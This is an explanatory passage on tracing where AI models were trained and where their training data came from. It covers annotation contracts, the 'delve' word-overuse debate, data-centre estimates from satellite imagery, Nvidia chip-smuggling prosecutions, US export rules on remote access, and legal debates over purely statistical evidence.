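OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Around three dozen people did the work and took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

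The contracts connect the work to OpenAI, and the payslips connect it to particular people in Kenya. OpenAI also confirmed that Sama's employees there had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT. There is very little doubt about where those labels came from, because the client's statement, the contractor's documents and the workers' accounts all match.

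The labels made in Kenya were for a filter. The documents don't show that anybody in Kenya wrote or ranked the answers from which ChatGPT learned its style. That is separate annotation work, and OpenAI doesn't publish who does it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the main sources of new human-made training data as "Not disclosed".

### Did African annotators teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

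Without records, people have tried to work out where annotators live from how the model writes. The best-known attempt concerns the word "delve".

ChatGPT is known to use the word "delve" unusually often. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2024) counted words in 14 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. In early 2024, "delves" appeared about 25 times as often as expected from the earlier trend. The obvious explanation is that many scientists had started writing their abstracts with chatbots.

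In April 2024, Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that models use "delve" so often because they learned to write a little like the people in Africa whom AI companies hire to give feedback on the models' answers. Hern wrote that the word is much more common in business English in Nigeria than in England or the United States, and the explanation spread quickly.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that had become much more common in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT also overused. They found no evidence that the design of the models, the choice of algorithm or the original training text caused this overuse.

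That left human feedback, in which people compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Juzek and Ward compared versions of Meta's Llama before and after this training, and the results were consistent with feedback playing a role. They also ran an online experiment in which people judged texts with and without the words. The participants seemed to react differently to "delve", the most famous of the words, than to the others, so the experiment didn't explain its overuse. Perhaps too many people had by then learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI.

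In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward imitated the feedback process more closely. This time, participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain overused words. The result makes it more likely that feedback causes the overuse, but it still doesn't show where ChatGPT's annotators lived.

The African explanation needs every step in this chain to be true:

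| Step | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT overuses "delve" | Word counts in abstracts, and comparisons with ChatGPT's own text | Very little |
| Human feedback caused it | Tests on Llama, and experiments with volunteers | Any test on ChatGPT itself |
| The people who gave the feedback worked in Africa | TIME's documents about a filter | A record of who ranked ChatGPT's answers |
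| They favoured "delve" because of their local English | Hern's comparison of business English | The annotators' actual choices |

The third step is the weakest because TIME's documents are about Kenya, while Hern's example is Nigeria, and the Kenyan workers labelled disturbing text instead of choosing between well-written answers.

Some direct evidence suggests that most of the people who chose between responses were not African. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's immediate predecessor, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the annotation company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports a survey of these contractors, which 19 answered. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. The only African nationality was Zimbabwean, at 5%, or one person.

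The survey doesn't refute the African explanation. Fewer than half the contractors answered, nationality is not the same as place of work, and OpenAI could have hired different people for ChatGPT a few months later. But it is the only published record of this kind, and anyone who inferred the annotators' country from "delve" would have been wrong about InstructGPT. People in Manila or Chicago may also think "delve" sounds educated, in which case the word isn't evidence of where they live.

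### Human-made data that a model wrote

Even a claim that people made the data needs checking. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They used records of the workers' keystrokes and a classifier for AI text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

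Suppose some of Tarn's annotators in Madagascar did the same with ChatGPT. The contract, payslips and sign-in records would correctly place the workers in Madagascar, but OpenAI's servers would have produced much of the text. Tarn's developer would have unknowingly trained on a competitor's outputs, and a watermark test might come back positive. Keystroke records can help reveal this because a long answer pasted all at once looks very different from one that somebody typed.

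### Which country a dataset comes from

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has done the largest study of where public training datasets come from. For *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), Longpre, Singh and colleagues manually checked nearly 4,000 datasets from 1990 to 2024. They assigned countries to each dataset according to its creators' organisations, such as universities and companies.

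The datasets came from 659 organisations in 67 countries and covered 608 languages. More than 90% came from Europe and North America and fewer than 4% from Africa, according to *MIT Technology Review*. African and South American organisations accounted for less than 0.2% of the content, measured in tokens of text or hours of recordings. The number of languages and countries represented has grown over time, but the researchers found no significant improvement in relative representation since 2013.

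Counting datasets by the organiser's country is a sensible way to study who controls and publishes them, since a paper almost always gives its authors' employers, but it is a poor way to find out where the text was written. The *Aya Dataset* (2024) contains prompts and answers in 65 languages, and about 3,000 contributors in 119 countries took part in the project. The research arm of Cohere, a Canadian company, organised it, so this method would assign the whole dataset to Canada.

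The same rule can also err in the opposite direction. If a university in Nairobi published a collection of American web pages, the rule would assign it to Kenya. Language isn't a reliable substitute, because someone in Paris, Montreal or Antananarivo may have written a French answer. If the 40,000 ranked pairs behind Tarn were public, the audit would assign them to Ireland, where the developer is registered.

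Anyone who wants to know which country the writers were in has to ask whoever paid them. Annotation platforms usually record each worker's payout country and sign-in IP addresses, and the time of each task. Some datasets' instructions restrict the work to people in certain countries, but a worker can get around this with a VPN or a borrowed account. Bank details are harder to fake than an IP address, but they show where a worker is paid, which may not be where they did the work.

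## Physical and trade evidence about data centres and chips

An annotator can work anywhere with a laptop, but training a large model takes a building full of chips. Outsiders can examine satellite images of the building, look up its permits and sometimes trace its chips through trade records.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from public evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Researchers can combine images of these with several kinds of document:

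| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | When builders cleared the land, finished the roof and installed cooling, and sometimes whether the fans are turning | Some buildings have no obvious cooling outside. A standard AWS one can still hold tens of thousands of chips |
| Building permits and tax agreements | Address, owner, blueprints and number of buildings | Plans change, and many local governments don't publish them |
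| Air-quality permits | Number and size of the backup generators or gas turbines | Backup power can be far below what the site uses at its peak |
| Grid connection | Roughly how much power the site can draw | The site may have its own turbines, or may not use its full connection yet |
| Company reports and filings | Power, and occasionally the number of chips | The figure may describe a plan |

Images are most useful for refuting a claim about a date. *Huawei Horinger*, a page in Epoch AI's directory, follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. It reports that in March 2026 a crane still stood over Building 4 and no vapour was visible above its cooling towers. By 12 May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI judged that the building was operating. If a company claimed to have used the whole of Building 4 for a training run in January 2026, the claim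 would very probably be false.

### From cooling fans to a number of chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough measure of the computing inside. Epoch AI first estimates the IT power, which is the electricity that the computing equipment uses:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

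One method estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from features such as the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, a count of seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, gave an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Such precise tests are rare, and the estimates won't always be this close.

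The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI use, is a better guide to the usual uncertainty. Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each building there, including the cooling equipment and direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147. Supposing the chips are Nvidia Blackwells that each draw 1.2 kilowatts, the number in one building is roughly:

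- Computing equipment's share of the power: 147 ÷ 1.4 = 105 megawatts.
- Power for each chip, with its share of the servers and network: 1.2 × 1.74 = 2.09 kilowatts.
- Chips: 105 megawatts ÷ 2.09 kilowatts = about 50,000.

The 1.4 is the higher of Epoch AI's two default allowances for cooling and other losses, and it suits an air-cooled site like this one. The lower default, 1.2, would give 59,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For this site, that range is 75 to 147 megawatts, or 36,000 to 70,000 chips.

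Larger mistakes happen when someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The type of chip is often a guess as well. Unless a company has disclosed the type, Epoch AI works out which chips the owner was buying at the time and assumes that they went into service about three months later. This method would miss smuggled chips because they won't appear in the owner's known purchases.

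### From a site that could to a site that did

A building with 50,000 chips could run 24 jobs the size of Tarn 2's at once. If Tarn 2's training used 3,700 megawatt-hours over 90 days, it drew 1.7 megawatts on average. The six estimates for a single Abilene building differ by up to 51 megawatts, so nobody could detect Tarn 2's run from the cooling equipment. Nobody could pick it out of the building's total electricity use either without knowing what the other chips were doing.

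Power is more informative for very large runs. Only a limited number of sites can support a run that needs 100 megawatts for three months, and a site with a 20-megawatt connection can be ruled out. But finding the right site by elimination would require a complete list of sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

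Even if only one site were large enough, the investigator would still have to establish who was using it, and AI developers' contracts for renting capacity are often secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative", even though Google owns both the chips and DeepMind. The owner's name would be much weaker evidence at a site with several unrelated tenants.

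Arithmetic can test whether a developer's account is possible. The Chinese company Meituan said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates the computation at 10²⁵ operations. On chips of the likely type, that would take about 1.7 million chip-days, or roughly 33 days on 50,000 chips. Meituan also said its chips had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out Huawei's newer models and fits its older Ascend 910B. The account is therefore consistent, and it was specific enough that these checks could have contradicted it. They don't show that Meituan used those chips, however, and the link still rests on the company's own statement.

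### Did DeepSeek train a model on banned chips in Inner Mongolia?

The US does not allow Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China. On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on them, and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. The official also repeated the separate allegation of distillation.

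The Information, a technology news site, had published a similar story in December 2025. Its unnamed sources described buyers who installed servers in data centres outside China, then dismantled the servers and shipped the parts to China. That month Nvidia called reports of such schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling $2.5 Billion of AI Tech*. Reuters described the official's statement as confirmation by the US government. However, the statement is a second piece of evidence only if the official and The Information's sources learned of the chips independently, which is unclear from either account.

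The official told Reuters that the model might come out the following week but, in Reuters' account, did not name it. The official probably meant V4, which DeepSeek released in preview two months later, on 24 April. DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. Neither statement identifies the hardware used for the main training run, as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out.

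According to a leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to 4,000 recent Nvidia ones. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found this ratio reasonable for running models. For training, they estimate that one top Nvidia chip is equivalent to eight to ten of Huawei's, which would make the 16,000 chips equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia ones. They think the Huawei chips could have served DeepSeek's customers and done much of the later training, and that DeepSeek still appears to keep Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

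In the table, a record is a document or publication that itself shows the fact in question, testimony is somebody's statement, and an inference is a conclusion drawn from other facts.

| Item | Kind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwells | Testimony from one unnamed official | The official gave no source |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | Apparently an inference, since Reuters' wording is "likely" | Nobody has named a building |
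| Smugglers dismantled servers abroad and shipped the parts | Testimony from The Information's unnamed sources | The official may have relied on the same sources |
| Such smuggling is "far-fetched" | Testimony from Nvidia | Nvidia sold the chips and can't see everything that buyers do with them |
| V4 works well on Huawei chips | Testimony from DeepSeek | It concerns running the model more than training it |
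| DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips | Testimony, in a leaked transcript | It does not describe what V4's main run used |
| The main run used Nvidia chips | Inference from the chips' relative speeds and DeepSeek's past practice | It does not show which Nvidia chips, or where they were |
| DeepSeek released V4's preview on 24 April | Record | It has no bearing on where training happened |

The only record in the table is the release itself. DeepSeek quite likely used Nvidia chips for the main run, but they could have been older ones it had bought legally, or Blackwells it rented outside China. The claim about Blackwells in Inner Mongolia depends on the official, and outsiders can't check it. It would still be wrong to dismiss the claim, because officials may have excellent intelligence that they can't publish.

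The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators of its American chips. Finding no trace of Blackwells in the released files would therefore fit the accusation and DeepSeek's innocence equally well. Rounding patterns in V4's outputs can't show which chips trained it either, because they come from the machine that runs the model.

Later reports about DeepSeek in Inner Mongolia don't settle the question, because they describe future plans rather than the site in the allegation. ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* reports that the company plans a campus in Ulanqab, a city in the region, and hopes to open part of it in late 2027 or early 2028, which is too late for V4. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* reports that DeepSeek also wants to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in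 the region, mainly for running models.

Satellite images would probably not settle the question either. A few thousand Blackwells need around 10 megawatts, and their cooling fans look the same as those used for Huawei's chips. The serial number of a Blackwell found in Inner Mongolia would be far better evidence, because Nvidia's sales records could identify its original buyer. Investigators would still need evidence linking the chip to V4.

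### A smuggling case with dummy servers

Trade evidence can easily mislead, as the best-documented case so far shows. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. The account below follows the summary of the indictment by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

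1. A company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and false documents named it as the final user.
2. The manufacturer, which assembled many of the servers in the United States, often shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer from there.
3. A logistics company repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth went between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.
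4. The conspirators put thousands of non-working replicas in the places where the buyer was supposed to be storing its servers.

The replicas were for the manufacturer's own auditors, who inspected a warehouse in August 2025. Before an inspection by the US Commerce Department, two men used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then attached them to the replicas and their boxes. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded this.

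The prosecutors did not name the manufacturer. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, it is widely believed to be Super Micro, whose co-founder Wally Liaw is one of the three defendants. The company is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. Willy Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial from November to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). The third defendant, Steven Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

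Sun's guilty plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, because people rarely admit to crimes like these unless they committed them. It doesn't prove the case against Liaw or necessarily confirm every figure in the indictment.

Ordinary trade records would have placed these servers in the wrong country. Customs entries for the first part of the journey could have been accurate, since the servers did go to Taiwan and Southeast Asia, but would not have covered the trip to China. The invoices named a real buyer, and an inspector who counted the boxes and compared the stickers with the sales list might have found no discrepancies.

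Turning the machines on would have been a much better test than reading the stickers, because a replica can't report a chip's serial number electronically or sign a timed location check. Inspectors could also have tested a random sample, so that the conspirators could not pass by preparing a few working machines in advance.

The conspirators' encrypted messages are probably the best evidence of the destination, since they include discussions of where in China to send the servers. The surveillance video is direct evidence of the deception, but not of where the real servers were.

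Customs descriptions can be false from the start. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the paperwork described goods such as "adapter modules" and that more than $50 million in payments led back to China. According to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*, prosecutors also described chips relabelled with the name of a fake company, SANDKYAN. A search of customs data for "Nvidia" or "GPU" would have missed these chips, and the payments were better evidence of who wanted them.

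None of this shows where anybody trained a model. At an assumed price of $400,000 per eight-chip server, $510 million buys about 10,200 chips, five times as many as Tarn 2 needed. The buyers could have trained large models with them, but the prosecutors identified neither the buyers nor any model in their announcement. The case makes The Information's story about DeepSeek, which Nvidia called "far-fetched", more plausible, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek obtained Blackwells the same way.

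### What the authorities have said about Megaspeed

The US Commerce Department has been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, diverted chips to China. In June 2025, American agents and Singaporean officials checked its premises and interviewed its chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement, issued on 16 November, did not announce any charges or describe what the agents had found.

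A week later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, so they need a licence for American goods and will probably not get one. The official reason is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, not a finding that they diverted anything, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. The Treasury secretary had publicly complained about the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), so the timing doesn't suggest that investigators had just found something new. Likewise, it is not evidence in DeepSeek's favour that the US has held off listing it.

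Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba, which owns one of the other six companies, called its inclusion a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Nvidia's internal review in December 2025 found no evidence of diversion, as UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports.

The date Nvidia put a company on its "no sell" list may not be the date deliveries ended. Nvidia put Megaspeed on the list in June 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia said the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed.

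Megaspeed's largest customer is reportedly Alibaba, which rents computing power from it. So even if all the chips stayed in Southeast Asia, a Chinese company may have used them.

### The US rule on remote access

American controls used to be much stricter about shipping chips to China than about renting them to Chinese companies elsewhere. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes the rule that BIS announced on 16 November 2026 as an attempt to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November.

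A supplier now needs a licence to send restricted chips to a data centre in any country if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a certain amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For Nvidia's H100:

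- One chip: 1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832.
- Chips at the limit: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 760.

With Blackwell chips, which are about two and a half times as fast, the limit is roughly 300. Either set of chips would fit in a corner of one Abilene building and use about a megawatt, so satellite images can't show whether a customer is above the limit.

**Linked sites.** Suppose a cloud company rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia. Each group is below the limit, but their combined total processing performance of 14.2 million is above it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the two sites count together if the company's network lets them work as one pool. An investigator would therefore need network diagrams and job records as well as the two addresses.

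The supplier has to find out how the foreign data centre checks its customers, and whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the problem before going ahead.

Here a gap in the supplier's records counts against the supplier, unlike in Getty's case, where gaps in Stability's records did not help Getty. But a data centre might keep its customer list secret for ordinary commercial reasons, so its refusal to disclose the list would not be good evidence that a Chinese company had trained a model there.

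**Headquarters.** The rule covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country, and customers from anywhere else that train models for a company in such a country. Suppose a Beijing company bought Tarn's Irish developer while the developer was still renting its 2,048 GPUs in Finland. If the GPUs were H100s, they would total about 32 million units, well above the limit. The data centre would now be supplying a Chinese-headquartered group, even though the chips would still be in the same building and might be running the same job. Katten explains that a change like this counts as a transfer that BIS must authorise.

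The machine's location still matters for some purposes. Exporters now need a licence to send restricted chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Shipments to these countries are exempt if the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports.

How the chips are used can also matter. Computing that a customer uses only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do, is exempt if the supplier gives BIS certain information. The same chips would lose the exemption if the customer used them to generate text.

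The engineers who flew to Malaysia with their suitcases rented about 300 servers. If each server held eight H100s, they rented about 2,400 chips, roughly three times the limit. An investigator checking whether the rule applied would have had to trace the ownership of the employer's Malaysian company through its offshore parent to Beijing.

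## Whether general usage and indirect signals are enough

An investigator with no record of the training, computation or data creation itself may still know where a company usually works, what chips it owns and who pays its bills. Whether these indirect signals prove where the work took place depends partly on arithmetic and partly on who is deciding.

### Multiplying the odds

The arithmetic has a standard form:

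posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds compare two claims before a new piece of evidence, and posterior odds compare them afterwards. Suppose a firm computes answers in two regions, A and B, and runs 80% of its jobs in A. The prior odds that it computed a particular answer in A are 80 to 20, or 4:1. A chip test then points to a type of GPU that is twice as common in A as in B, and someone later finds a log entry with A listed as the region.

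| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds for A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice only | None yet | 4:1 | 80% |
| Chip type | 2 | 8:1 | 89% |
| Log entry | 50 | 400:1 | 99.75% |

The log's ratio of 50 follows from its error rate. Suppose the log names A for practically every job that ran in A, but also, by mistake, for 2% of the jobs that ran in B. An entry naming A is then 50 times as likely if the job ran in A as if it ran in B.

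It is tempting to conclude from the 2% that any entry naming A is 98% certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes this mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the chance of seeing the entry if the job ran in B with the chance that the job ran in B, given the entry. The second figure also depends on how often the firm uses A:

| Share of jobs the firm runs in A | Probability of A after the same log entry |
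|---|---|
| 80% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |

When nobody knows the right starting probability, or prior, it is sensible to try a range. The choice matters less when the evidence is very strong. In a Minnesota paternity case from 1983, an expert testified to a genetic match that about one unrelated man in 1,121 would share. For any prior above about 0.8%, the match made it at least 90% probable that the defendant was the father.

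Odds can be converted into a probability only if the claims cover every possibility. Suppose the firm also has a small region C, and 80% of its answers come from A, 16% from B and 4% from C. A certain error message appears in 10% of A's answers, 5% of B's and all of C's. If the disputed answer contains the message, the odds of A over B are 10:1, which would make the probability of A 91% if C didn't exist. With C included, it is only 62.5%. An investigator who didn't know about C, perhaps because a reseller ran it, would be far too confident in A.

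### Evidence that counts only once

Multiplying several likelihood ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the firm's billing program copies the region from the log. The bill will then name A whenever the log does, wherever the job ran, so its own ratio is 1 once the log entry is known. Someone who counted a ratio of 50 for each would get 4 × 50 × 50, or 10,000:1, when the correct figure is 200:1. Similarly, two news reports that rely on the same official count as one piece of evidence, however many details they share.

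Courts have made this mistake. In 1964 the police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins for a robbery in Los Angeles because they matched a description of the robbers. The prosecutor had a mathematician multiply the supposed frequencies of six features, including a man with a beard (1 in 10), a man with a moustache (1 in 4) and a yellow convertible (1 in 10). The product was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because nobody had a reliable source for the frequencies and because the features weren't independent, since men with beards often have moustaches.

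The same error is easy to make with location claims. A company may have a Helsinki office, Finnish engineers, job adverts in Finnish and a Finnish tax number. If each were three times as likely for a model trained in Finland than for one trained elsewhere, multiplying the four ratios would give 81. But all four follow from the fact that the company is Finnish, so together they provide little more evidence than one of them would.

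Indirect signals can be very strong evidence when they are independent. Suppose a network company recorded a transfer the size of the training data into a building in region A the day before a run began. Suppose the building's electricity meter also recorded a sharp drop at the hour when, according to the developer's technical report, the run crashed. If each signal is ten times as likely for a run in A as for one elsewhere, together they raise the odds in favor of A from 4:1 to 400:1 without any log, as much as the chip test and the log entry did together.

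### Claims about a total and claims about one item

General usage is good evidence about totals. If a firm usually runs 80% of its jobs in location A, then about 800,000 of a million jobs ran there. That estimate may be all a carbon accountant needs, but it doesn't identify which jobs ran in A.

Rare events show the difference most clearly. If each output has a chance p of some event, and the N outputs are independent, the chance that the event happens at least once is:

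1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a fault sends one prompt in 100,000 out of the EU, and a provider handles a million prompts. The expected number that left is ten, and the chance that at least one did is over 99.99%, so the provider's statement that no prompt ever left is almost certainly false. Yet a customer can be 99.999% confident that any given prompt stayed, and the calculation doesn't show which prompts left. The judge in Getty's case accepted an inference from overall usage to at least one occurrence when she found that some user in the UK had probably generated a watermark.

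The formula also assumes that prompts are routed independently. If there is a 5% chance that a firewall blocks all foreign routing, the probability that at least one prompt left the country can't exceed 95%, even after a billion prompts.

A dispute over DNA databases involved the same distinction. In 2008 the police searched 338,000 profiles and found that only John Puckett's matched traces from a crime in 1972. About one man in 1.1 million would match by chance. An expert for the defence multiplied that probability by the size of the database and got about one in three, which made the match look weak. (The formula above gives 26%.) Critics of this method reply that it estimates the chance that somebody in the database would match by accident, whereas the court had to decide about Puckett. Testing other people doesn't weaken the match with him, and each person it excludes is one fewer possible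 culprit.

Suppose investigators are looking for a data centre among 500 possible sites. They check one and find that its power cuts fit the interruptions in a leaked training log. A wrong site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting. The prior odds for the site are 1:499 and the likelihood ratio is 1,000, so the posterior odds are about 2:1, or 67%. That is well below the 99.9% that a reader might infer from the 1 in 1,000 figure. If the investigators then check the other 499 sites and none fits, the first site is almost certainly the right one, provided the right one was on the list.

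### Buses, gatecrashers and cabs

Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a high probability based only on proportions is enough proof. The usual starting point is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). At about one in the morning, a bus forced a woman's car off course on Main Street in Winthrop, and she hit a parked car. She couldn't identify the bus. Rapid Transit had the only franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable listed a bus leaving at 12:45 for a half-hour trip.

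The court decided this was not enough to put before a jury, because a private or chartered bus could have used the street. It wrote that, at most, the "mathematical chances somewhat favor" the claim, but it required "actual belief" in the truth of the claim, based on the evidence.

Later writers turned the case into a puzzle with exact numbers. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* uses a version with 100 buses on the route, 80 of them from the Blue Bus company. The real court had no such percentage, and nobody had counted the chartered buses, so the case is weaker authority against relying on an 80% figure than people often assume. American courts have also been inconsistent. In *Kaminsky v Hertz*, a Michigan appeal court accepted evidence that Hertz owned 90% of the yellow trucks with its logo.

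Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid. There were no tickets and no witnesses. For any one spectator, the probability that they had not paid is 50.1%, so on a simple reading of the civil standard the organisers should win. But they could then sue all 1,000 in turn and collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 people had already paid. Cohen concluded that courts should compare the strength of each side's case, using a kind of probability in which strengthening one side's case does not automatically weaken the other's.

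Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, tried to explain what such evidence lacks. In one of her examples, a cab causes an accident on a night when Red Cab operates 60% of the cabs in town. In another, two men independently shoot at a third. One fires 95 pellets, the other fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. The man who fired 95 pellets is 95% likely to have fired the fatal one, but most people would hesitate to convict him of murder on that basis.

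Her answer is that good evidence has a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. There are several ways to have one:

- **The fact caused the evidence.** A witness says the cab looked red, and its being red would explain that.
- **The evidence points to a cause of the fact.** Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, and it turned into a drunken brawl.
- **Both have the same cause.** A red cab hit another car four blocks further on, and its driver seemed drunk.

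The proportion of red cabs has no such connection to this accident. Thomson argues that if the jury relies on it and is right, it is right only by luck. She doesn't say that a witness is always more reliable, and she accepts that statistics can have this kind of connection. For example, if an employer's workforce differs sharply from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

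Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, make the difference more precise. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. For example, the evidence that a bus was blue might be a witness who is 70% reliable, or the fact that Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but the ownership figure would have been the same.

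But they don't think courts should value this for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think anyone who chose the first would be making a fetish of knowledge, a view they return to in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*.

Their legal argument is about incentives instead. If 98% of the people in a stadium are gatecrashers and the court relies on that figure, a man at the gate knows that he will lose whether or not he buys a ticket, so he has no reason to buy one. They accept that incentives are often more complicated, especially for companies. Michael Pardo, in a rival account, prefers "safety", which roughly means that a belief could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) doubt that safety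 is useful here and remain sceptical that theories of knowledge should decide legal policy.

### Replies from those who accept high probability

Most philosophers who write about these cases argue against relying on the statistic alone. Lewis Ross calls a defence of making Blue Bus pay "heretical" in the recent debate. But there are serious replies, including Hedden and Colyvan's *Legal Probabilism* (2019), which defends the view that standards of proof are best understood as probabilities.

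One reply is that the intuition against statistical evidence is a bias. Courts convict on the word of eyewitnesses, who make many mistakes, so it seems odd to reject a statistic that is right more often. Excluding good statistics also leads courts to make more errors, which hurt people. Anyone who thinks a witness is different in kind has to explain why, since the jury's trust in the witness also depends on how often similar witnesses are right.

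Another reply accepts the intuition but denies that the probability is so high. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Kaye argues that when a claimant offers only a percentage, the lack of other evidence is itself suspicious and should lower the court's estimate of the probability. Dale Nance similarly argues that a claimant should not win when evidence that the court would reasonably expect to see is missing. This reply works well for the bus case, where the claimant could have looked for a driver or a damaged bus, but less well for the rodeo case, where Cohen stipulated that there was nothing else to find.

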